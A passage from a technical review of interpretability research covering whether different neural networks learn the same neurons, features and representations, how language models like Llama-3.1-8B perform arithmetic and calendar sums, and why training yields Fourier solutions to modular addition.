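The conjecture about all groups is harder to test. On a clock face, each frequency puts the numbers in a definite order, so it is clear which ones are neighbors. In most groups, closeness can be defined in many ways, and a researcher who chose a definition after seeing the network could probably find approximate cosets in almost any network. A fair test would have to specify which sets count as approximate cosets before anyone examines the network.

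## Whether different networks learn the same things

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim known as universality, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors that respond to texture next to blur, in four image classifiers with different architectures. A couple of simple features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They thought that if universality was mostly false, researchers would have to give up on a general catalogue of features, like a periodic table, and concentrate on a few important models, hoping that these stopped changing every year.

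### Five claims under one name

"Universality" covers at least five claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same neurons | Most neurons in one network have a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs | Most neurons have no such counterpart |
| Same features | Both networks represent the same properties, and tests rule out other properties that merely tend to occur with them | One network does the task without a property that the other relies on |
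| Same circuits | Matching features connect in the same way, and matching interventions have the same effects | The features match but their connections don't |
| Same abstract algorithm | Both networks compute the algorithm's intermediate results, and patching these changes the outputs as predicted | One network gets the right answers without one of those results |
| Same overall geometry | The networks agree about which inputs are similar, more than chance and more than untrained networks do | The agreement disappears after a correction for chance |

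The condition about properties that occur together comes from Olah and colleagues. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, so a high correlation between two neurons doesn't show that they detect the same thing.

The still weaker claim that networks give the same outputs is often false too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The predictions quickly became more alike early in training, then moved apart, then slowly came together again, though the smaller models never completed this last step. The models also agreed more on common words and function words such as "of" than on rare words and content words.

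### Neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different random weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. The researchers matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated most with its own. In the first layer, the correlations between matched neurons ranged from about 0.3 to near 1, so some neurons had a near-perfect counterpart and others had no close one.

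Some neurons may have no one-to-one match in another network because the two networks use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network uses six neurons for faces and another uses five, a one-to-one matching must leave one neuron unmatched, even though both networks represent faces equally well. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared small subspaces of activations but not the particular neurons that span them.

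In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues similarly compared five versions of GPT-2. All five had the same architecture and training data, to make shared neurons as likely as possible. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through each version and measured how strongly neurons in different versions correlated. Because a search through thousands of neurons will always find some correlation, they subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons. After that, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3 percent) had a correlation above 0.5, compared with about 4 percent in GPT-2 small.

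Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, but most neurons do not recur across networks on any reasonable cutoff. The neurons that do recur are usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, some to the token after a comma and some to medical text. Recurrence is therefore a useful way to find neurons worth studying.

### Features and circuits

Features are harder to compare because someone has to find them first. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions (a dictionary) and represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Two dictionaries can differ even when they are trained on the same network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different seeds and found that 91.8 percent of features had a match in the other dictionary when each had 512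 features, but only 54.5 percent did when each had 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), dictionaries of 15 features matched at 93 percent on average, compared with about 30 percent in earlier work on large dictionaries.

If half the features in one network have no match in another, the cause may be a difference between the networks or between the dictionaries used to extract the features. A fair comparison needs to include how well two dictionaries trained on the same network agree.

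Another approach is to train a single dictionary on several networks at once. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variance in the models' activations as four separate dictionaries did. This figure is not strong evidence for shared features on its own, because the training method rewards agreement by penalizing the dictionary whenever one model's features fail to reconstruct another model's activations. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these models. They also froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only the parts that translate in and out, with almost no loss of quality, which is stronger evidence.

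*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also uses a shared dictionary, and checks whether a feature responds to the same inputs in different models. For each of 590 features, the researchers listed the inputs that activated it most in each model, then divided the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.569. If the lists are equally long, two models share about 73 percent of a typical feature's top inputs. This is a large overlap, but not enough to treat the features as interchangeable.

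The evidence on circuits is thinner. Trott's previous-token heads, for example, matched well in timing but poorly in location. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that even within a single model, circuits found for one wording of a task, such as finding the indirect object, often failed on another wording. Among 136 pairs of wordings, the circuits' most important connections had a median overlap of 0.45 when transfer failed in either direction, and 0.54 when both circuits transferred. These figures are so close that overlap alone is a poor test of whether two circuits do the same thing. And if one network uses different circuits for two versions of a task, anyone claiming that two networks share a circuit for that task has to specify which version they mean.

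Different networks can more easily share an algorithm because its description leaves out more detail. McCracken and colleagues compare their account of modular addition to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. In their account, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. A description this abstract could cover any network that gets the right answers, so a claim that networks share an algorithm should name the intermediate results that every network must compute.

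### How a measure can make networks look alike or different

Comparisons of overall geometry avoid the need to find features, since they only ask how a network arranges its inputs. But there are many ways to compare two arrangements. Here are three invented networks with two neurons each, and their activations for four pictures:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
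| Dog | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Car | (10, 0) | (6, 8) | (10, 0) |
| Truck | (10, 5) | (2, 11) | (10, 8) |

In network A, one neuron separates vehicles from animals and the other separates large from small. B is a rotated copy of A, so the distances between items are the same, but each neuron mixes the two properties. C has the same neuron separating vehicles from animals as A, but the animals are closer together and the vehicles are further apart.

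- *By neurons, C is more like A.* The best matches for A's two neurons have correlations of 1.00 and 0.67 in C, and 0.94 and 0.35 in B.
- *By distances, B is more like A.* In fact it is identical. The cat and the dog are 5 apart in both, but only 1 apart in C.
- *By nearest neighbors, all three are the same.* The cat is always closest to the dog, and the car to the truck.

These answers are all correct, but they suit different purposes. A researcher needs the first kind of similarity to reuse an explanation of a single neuron, but may need only the last to find out whether networks group things in the same way.

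### Geometry and scale

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared networks by checking whether inputs that were nearest neighbors in one network's activations were also nearest neighbors in another's. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then showed vision models pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and checked whether pictures with similar activations had captions with similar activations. Better language models agreed more with the vision models.

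The highest agreement was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is high. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbors for each, chance agreement between two layers is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. So 0.16 is far above chance, but the networks share, on average, fewer than two of every ten neighbors.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two properties of large models inflate such scores. Wider layers look more alike by chance on many measures. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis. If $\tau_\alpha$ is the score that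 shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau_\alpha}{1 - \tau_\alpha},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if shuffled data can reach 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between inputs at once. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For scores based on nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on local neighborhoods and found little evidence that they converge on a global arrangement.

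*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbor scores are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the samples together using the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This measure also rose with model size after the correction, and it closely tracked the nearest-neighbor score across the 204 pairs (a rank correlation of 0.968).

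Then they made both measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two distances, $D_1$ and $D_2$, agree. Apart from a step that puts the models on the same scale, the weight is

$$w = \left(\frac{\min(D_1, D_2)}{\max(D_1, D_2)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

For the invented networks A and C, the cat and dog get a weight of 1/5 at $\tau = 1$, and the car and truck get 5/8. The nearest-neighbor score falls from 1 to 0.41, and to below 0.01 at $\tau = 0.1$. The real models also lost most of their agreement, keeping 39 percent of the local score and 35 percent of the global one at $\tau = 0.1$, and about 6 percent of each at $\tau = 0.01$. The rise in scores with model size also flattened out. The models therefore converge mostly on which inputs are close to which, and much less on how close they are.

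Even that agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it drops as the dataset grows while the number of neighbors compared stays fixed. Vision and language models agree fairly well about broad classes, but not about how items are arranged within a class. In a small dataset, the models can agree by placing a dog near other dogs, but in a very large one they have to place it near the same particular dogs.

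Networks can also represent inputs similarly but process them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They used CKA without Gröger's correction, so the first figure is probably too high, but width alone can't easily explain the drop because the models don't get narrower partway through.

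### What might cause convergence

One proposed cause is *shared data statistics*. Huh and colleagues give an argument for networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In an idealized world, the best such network gives events $a$ and $b$ vectors whose inner product is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. If dogs and leashes occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 2.1, whether the network learned from pictures or from text. The argument requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, so it predicts that convergence will fail where one medium leaves something out. No caption fully conveys a solar eclipse, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech. More detailed captions did increase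 agreement in Huh's experiment. *Back into Plato's Cave* confirms this but finds that the gain levels off well before vision and language models agree as closely as two models of the same kind.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes a more specific prediction about networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view from another. Networks trained on different media should arrive at the same solution, up to a rotation, if the two views are separate observations of the same scene. They may not if one view is a damaged copy of the other, because each network can also learn features specific to its own medium. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of separate observations, aligned better than models 660 times larger, so size can't be essential to convergence, even if it usually helps.

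*Architecture* might also explain why networks are similar. If it were the main cause, networks would be similar before training, and those with different designs would diverge. Usama and Chang found some support for this. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with only 0.612 for trained models. A high score between two trained models may therefore have little to do with what they learned. But architecture can't explain why vision and language models agree, because nothing in an untrained network connects a picture of a dog with the word "dog".

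The third is *pressure toward simple solutions*. Training tends to find simple ways to fit the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in bigger models. They combine this with Cao and Yamins's principle that harder demands leave fewer solutions. Convergence should then fail in small models, in narrow tasks that allow shortcuts, and wherever several solutions are about equally simple. Fehlauer's small models fit this prediction. Usama and Chang's results are mixed. Models were more alike on math problems that most of them solved, as we would expect if few methods work. But on science questions and common misconceptions, they were more alike on problems that most of them failed. Simplicity is also hard to test as a cause unless researchers define it in advance, because almost any solution can seem simple once we know that networks find it.

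Shared data, shared architecture and a shared preference for simplicity don't explain which neurons a network learns. Gurnee's models had the first two in common, and presumably the third, but nearly all their neurons differed. Of the three, shared data is the best-supported explanation for why networks trained on different media form representations with similar coarse geometry.

### Why a regularity still needs a reason

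If every language model so far contained a certain circuit, we could expect to find it in the next one, but we wouldn't know why it forms or which models would lack it. If the training data causes it, the circuit could disappear in a model trained on another language or on computer code. If the architecture causes it, the circuit might remain when the data changes but disappear in a model with a new design.

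Simon and colleagues treat universal behaviors as showing which phenomena need explaining. But a theory can also succeed without universality. Newton's theory covers planets with different orbits because it shows how each orbit depends on the planet's position and speed. A theory of circuits could likewise predict that two networks will learn different circuits, if it specified which difference in training was responsible.

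## From small networks to language models: the case of arithmetic

Researchers know in unusual detail how small networks do modular addition when trained on nothing else. A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. Arithmetic is therefore a good test of whether an explanation of a small network predicts what a large one does.

Calendar questions are the closest match. "What month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12, and researchers had already found that language models represent months and weekdays as circles. Since small networks add by combining positions on circles, it was natural to predict that a language model would start at August on the month circle and rotate six places to February. The rotation would automatically wrap from December to January.

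In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the prediction failed. In a calculation with months, Llama first adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

### How Llama answers a calendar question

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and included plain sums such as "6+8=" for comparison. They searched the model's activations for a few directions that carry one variable, such as the starting month. If they found the right directions for the starting month, patching only the activations along those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

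At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, these patches worked for 93 to 99 percent of calendar questions, whether they changed the starting point or the number to add. Just after that MLP, patching the starting month mostly stopped working, but patching the answer now worked. So this MLP combines the two inputs. The researchers found the month circle at the name of the month in every part of the network, but at the last token it appeared reliably only around layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

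They then patched between tasks. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February" rather than "14". These patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, they did so about as often as Llama normally answers correctly. Patching the other way, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, produced "14" or sometimes "114", perhaps because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit. If both answers count as successes, this worked for more than 60 percent of month questions, and Llama never answered with a month.

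The best evidence against the month circle comes from different sums that lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 mean March, so they would be the same point on a circle with 12 places. But when the researchers patched them into plain sums, they led to different numbers, so Llama hadn't yet subtracted the extra 12. Llama's mistakes are also evidence against a circle, on which four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. With offsets of up to 24 months, Llama answered every question correctly if the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 percent if the sum was higher.

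Llama does use circles for the addition itself, but they suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and recovered Fourier features of the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The period is how many numbers fit once around the circle. With the same probes, they found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the calendar questions, where periods of 7, 12 and 24 would have been more natural. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, so it can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, but the one with period 20 can. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even. When the researchers removed the two neurons responsible for the period-2 circle, Llama gave more probability to the months on either side of the right one.

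The researchers also changed the coordinates directly. In "four months after March" the sum is 7, so setting the coordinates on the circles to those for 6 should change the answer from "July" to "June". On average this worked in all the tasks, but they had to make the new values ten times as large as usual, and it largely failed on some individual questions. Later layers probably use other information too.

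Only 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of those in the layer-18 MLP, write strongly to the directions that carry the sum in plain addition. By the same criterion, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28. They fall into groups, one for each of the six periods. This table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without them, for offsets of up to one full cycle in the calendar tasks:

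| Task | Normal model | Only the 28 neurons left in that MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 |
| Plain addition | 95 | 86 | 24 |

The number 28 depends on a cutoff that the researchers chose by eye. The cutoff probably excludes some neurons with long periods, since most of the extra errors in plain addition came from large numbers. Accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model can do some of the computation.

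Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and didn't analyze how it converts 14 to February. They also can't explain how it numbers the weekdays. Their patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The evidence against rotation on the month circle is strong, but the explanation they propose instead is still partly a mechanism sketch.

### Waves, rules of thumb and two-digit sums

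In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied plain sums of numbers up to 99 in three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the models represent each number as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test the fit, they patched the helix into GPT-J in place of the real activation. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

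Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition in GPT-J through three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers being added to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, after the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed for modular addition.

The name goes beyond what they showed. They couldn't find the exact operation that turns two helices into one, which is the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza in small networks. They also concede that the evidence is weaker for Llama and that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. Feucht's 28 neurons offer a clue about the missing step in Llama, whose MLP neurons multiply two quantities. In about 17 of them, one quantity depends mainly on the starting point and the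 other on the number to add, at least in calendar questions. A network could use such products to add angles, but nobody has shown that Llama does so by the Clock's formula. GPT-J's simpler neurons don't multiply this way, so GPT-J may combine the numbers differently.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion from a similar set of models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3). They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. For example, one neuron in the smaller Llama is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. This makes 158 more likely as the answer to 226 − 68. Other neurons respond to even numbers, or to answers with a certain remainder, and the right answer gets the highest score because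 many of these neurons raise it.

For each of the four basic operations, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 most important neurons in the second half of the smaller Llama and matched 91 percent to at least one such rule. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. On problems the model got wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less support than on problems it got right. The researchers had expected to find that too few rules covered the problems it got wrong, but those problems had slightly more matching neurons.

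Anthropic's researchers found something similar in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together the pathways give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

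Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same parts. If a neuron is active whenever the sum ends in 4, its activity can be described as a rule of thumb or as a wave with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues started from what individual neurons respond to. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance those neurons provide. The rest could come from rules that waves describe badly, and the Anthropic researchers did find features for numbers that begin with particular digits. Feucht's 28 neurons don't conflict with Nikankin's 3,200, because the 28 cover one step in one layer.

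The accounts do differ on whether the model represents the sum before it produces an answer. If the neurons only raised the scores of particular numbers, patching from "6+8=" into a calendar question should have produced "14". It produced "February", which suggests that Llama-3.1-8B computes a sum that later layers can use in more than one way. But that sum consists of several partial results, one for each period, which is close to what Nikankin and colleagues described.

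All these studies of Llama, GPT-J and Pythia depend on how the models split text into tokens, and each of these models stores a number such as 158 as a single token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for its arithmetic experiments, because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers. Gemma-2-9B reads numbers one digit at a time, so it must have some way of combining the digits. Nikankin and colleagues expect that such models might add differently, perhaps more as people do on paper.

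### What carried over from the small networks

Periodic encoding carried over from small networks to language models. Both represent numbers as positions on several circles and combine evidence from all of them. Someone who had studied only the small networks would have had good reason to look for periodic representations in a language model, and would have found them.

The small networks' specific algorithm didn't carry over to language models. A small network's circles all fit its modulus, so adding gives the remainder automatically. Llama's circles fit base 10, so the model needs a separate step to convert the sum to a month. The periods in language models also all divide 100, whereas the frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network have no obvious significance. Researchers looked for the longest periods partly because people write numbers in base 10, but the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 were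 clear in the data.

The part of the explanation that transferred to language models is therefore a mechanism schema: the model encodes numbers as waves with several periods, combines the two numbers within each period, and chooses the answer that is consistent across the periods. Researchers have to identify the periods and the combining operation for each model. The schema also doesn't specify which of its circles a model will use for a given task. The prediction about months was wrong because it relied on the assumption that the model would calculate with the month circle simply because that circle existed and was suitable.

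One possible reason for the failure is that a network trained only on modular addition has no other adder to reuse. A language model sees far more ordinary sums than questions about the months, so reusing its decimal adder may be easier to learn than building a separate one for each kind of cycle. If so, studying small networks one task at a time will systematically miss this kind of reuse. Researchers could test this by training a small network on ordinary and modular addition together, varying how common each is.

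### From a known circuit to new questions

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that finding a general circuit can justify trusting a model on questions nobody has tried, but only insofar as the new question activates the circuit and the circuit controls the answer. On their account, a procedure that works for any numbers supports trust in sums the model has never seen, whereas a learned link between one disease and its symptoms supports trust only in similar diagnoses.

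Either condition can fail, because many mechanisms contribute to a language model's output, and some are more reliable than others. A sound circuit may stay inactive, be outweighed by other mechanisms, or receive the wrong input. Queloz and Beckmann describe a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes. It contained an accurate street map, but on long detours it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position and then made impossible turns.

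They call the algorithm in Llama's adder "truly general and reliable", and expect it to handle new examples across the various forms that addition takes. Feucht's results support this much better for the sum than for the final answer. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, patching showed that it had computed the right sum in 63 percent of interventions. For "twenty months after October", it could reach 30 and still fail to convert it to June. The wording of the question also mattered. For offsets of up to a year, Llama named the right month 81 percent of the time in the standard question, but only 19 percent when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. The adder gives us some reason to expect a correct sum when a new question reaches it in the usual way, but we would need separate evidence about how the model reads the question and converts the sum to an answer.

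A researcher could get some of that evidence by patching from the new question into a plain sum and checking whether the right number comes out. If it doesn't, the model's answer could still have a sound basis. Queloz and Beckmann warn against assuming that a model has only one reliable way to do a task. They cite a study that found several circuits in GPT-2 that overlapped little and were each sufficient for the same task. An answer also isn't less sound because a rough rule helped produce it. Haiku's estimate of "near 92" is wrong on its own, but together with the last digit it gives exactly 95.

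## Why training produces the Fourier solution

Researchers can explain in detail how a trained network uses circles to add numbers. That explanation doesn't show why gradient descent arrives at circles, since many other settings of the weights would also work. For example, a wide enough network could store the whole addition table. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs another network that adds correctly, although its weights aren't concentrated on particular frequencies.

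One explanation is that the Fourier solution is the best one by a certain measure. Other explanations describe the training process, either as a sequence in which the network learns one frequency after another or as a competition among frequencies inside each neuron. All of this work concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which researchers usually call two-layer networks because they have two sets of weights. Most of these studies represent each input number as a *one-hot* vector, a list with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else.

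### The widest margin

The margin on one example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any example. Since anyone can increase the margin by doubling all the weights, a fair comparison has to fix their total size:

$$\max_{\|\theta\|\le 1}\ \min_{a,b}\ \Big( f(a,b)[a+b] - \max_{c \ne a+b} f(a,b)[c] \Big)$$

Here $f(a,b)[c]$ is the network's score for answer $c$ given inputs $a$ and $b$. Morwani and colleagues studied networks whose neurons square their input, with a prime modulus $n$ above 2 and at least $4(n-1)$ neurons. They proved that in every such network with the largest possible margin, each neuron's weights follow waves of a single frequency, and each of the $(n-1)/2$ frequencies appears in at least one neuron. For $n = 23$, the proof covers networks with at least 88 neurons, and those with the largest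 possible margin use all 11 frequencies.

Each neuron uses a single frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce its contribution to the average margin. A neuron has weights for $a$, weights for $b$ and output weights. For each frequency, its contribution depends on the product of that frequency's strengths in the three sets of weights. The squares of all these strengths, across all frequencies, can only add up to a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and the neuron uses one frequency, each strength is $\sqrt{1/3}$ and the product is 0.192. If it splits the weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength is $\sqrt{1/6}$ and the two products add up to 0.136, which is 29 percent less.

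Morwani and colleagues connected this to training through an earlier theorem about networks trained with a penalty for large weights. If training finds the lowest possible sum of loss and penalty, the margin approaches the maximum as the penalty's strength shrinks toward zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find that lowest sum, so the researchers trained some networks, which approached the predicted margin and developed single-frequency neurons. They used an unusual penalty, based on the cube of each neuron's size, because the proof required it. With an ordinary penalty and ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, about 90 percent of a typical neuron's power was in one frequency. The result seems to hold roughly outside the conditions of the proof, but it doesn't explain how training reaches this solution.

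### One frequency at a time

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks learn when their weights start very small. At first every neuron is *dormant*, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. A dormant neuron's weights change direction much faster than they change size, so the neuron turns toward whatever pattern best matches the network's remaining error. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to affect the output and becomes *active*. The active neurons then together reduce the error as far as they can, and the dormant ones turn toward the error that is left. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with long plateaus and sudden drops.

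For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues encoded each number as a fixed list of $n$ values shifted by that many places. Any such list is a sum of waves, and the theory predicts that the network will learn the strongest wave first. In their example, $n$ was 20 and the list contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss on each plateau is the sum of the squares of the strengths still to be learned, divided by $n$, so it starts at 6.56 and drops to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. A network with 18 neurons learned the frequencies in this order, and its loss closely followed the predicted curve. The theory also gives a minimum waiting time for each drop, which is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long, other things being equal.

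This is a prediction from the data, but it is of little use for the usual one-hot encoding, in which every frequency has the same strength. It is also an approximation. Kunin and colleagues proved that it matches gradient descent in the limit of tiny starting weights, but their proof covers only a much simpler type of network. For modular addition, they assumed that whole groups of neurons become active together. They acknowledge that real loss curves don't always have visible steps.

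### Competition inside a neuron

When the encoding treats all frequencies alike, any difference between them has to come from the random starting weights. He and colleagues, whose network of 512 ReLU neurons learned all 11 frequencies for $n = 23$, worked out how this happens. They trained it on all 529 pairs of numbers. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the scores are

$$f(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{512} \xi_m\, \sigma\big(\theta_m[x] + \theta_m[y]\big)$$

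where $\theta_m$ is the list of neuron $m$'s 23 input weights, $\xi_m$ is the list of its 23 output weights, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, here ReLU. After training, both lists follow waves of the same frequency $f$:

$$\theta_m[j] = \alpha\cos(\omega j + \phi), \qquad \xi_m[j] = \beta\cos(\omega j + \psi), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi f}{n}$$

The sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the phases, or shifts, are $\phi$ and $\psi$. In every neuron the output phase is twice the input phase, $\psi = 2\phi$, apart from full turns. To see why, add the two input waves:

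$$\cos(\omega x + \phi) + \cos(\omega y + \phi) = 2\cos\left(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{\omega(x+y)}{2} + \phi\right)$$

Squaring this doubles the angle in the last factor and produces a wave in $\omega(x+y) + 2\phi$. For the neuron to favor the answer $j = x + y$, its output wave needs the same $2\phi$ shift.

The network used ReLU instead of squaring, but the difference matters less than it seems because ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and the $x$ parts cancel out across the neurons. He and colleagues checked this by replacing the activation function after training. The network still got every answer right with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but with $x^3$ it got 4 percent right, about what guessing among 23 answers would achieve. Since squaring worked and is easier to analyze, they used it in their theory.

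Before training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of all 11 frequencies. While the weights are tiny, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, so the neurons hardly influence one another's gradients, and the frequencies within a neuron don't influence one another either. Each frequency has its own sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and its own misalignment $D = 2\phi - \psi$, which change as follows:

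$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2n\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx n\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -n\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

1. A frequency whose misalignment is less than a quarter turn starts growing at once. One with a larger misalignment shrinks at first, because $\cos D$ is negative.
2. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start out equal, $D$ moves toward zero. Larger weights speed this up.
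3. As $D$ approaches zero, growth speeds up further, since the rates also depend on how large $\alpha$ and $\beta$ already are.
4. The frequency that gets ahead soon dwarfs the others in that neuron.

Suppose two frequencies are already aligned, with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}\,\beta$ in both, and one starts out 20 percent larger. The equations predict that when the larger one has grown tenfold, it will be 3 times the size of the other. When it has grown a hundredfold, it will be 21 times the size, provided the weights are still small enough for the equations to hold. "Competition" is a slightly misleading name for this, since neither frequency slows the other's growth.

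He et al. compare the process to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting size and misalignment. In their experiments, a larger size and a smaller misalignment both helped a frequency win. Their proof covers only the case in which all frequencies start at the same size, where the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. If one frequency is larger and another is better aligned, finding the winner requires solving the equations numerically.

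The theory also assumes tiny starting weights, training on every pair, and continuous updates instead of separate steps. The squaring activation makes the analysis easier but trains badly, because a few neurons by chance grow so fast that they dominate the output. With ReLU, some of a neuron's weight goes to multiples of its main frequency. He and colleagues calculated that the push toward a multiple falls with the square of that multiple, so three times the main frequency receives roughly a ninth of the push that the main frequency does.

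### Grokking in three stages

*Grokking* is the name for what happens when a network fits its training examples early but generalizes to new ones only after much more training. To study it, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs for testing and added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. They distinguish three stages:

1. *Memorization.* After about 2,200 steps, the network gets every training pair right, along with about 70 percent of the test pairs. It hasn't learned to add, though. It simply can't tell 3 + 8 from 8 + 3, so it gets a test pair right if the reversed pair was in the training set. It fails on all the others. It also learns the training pairs that appear in both orders first, and for a while gets every pair that appears in only one order wrong.
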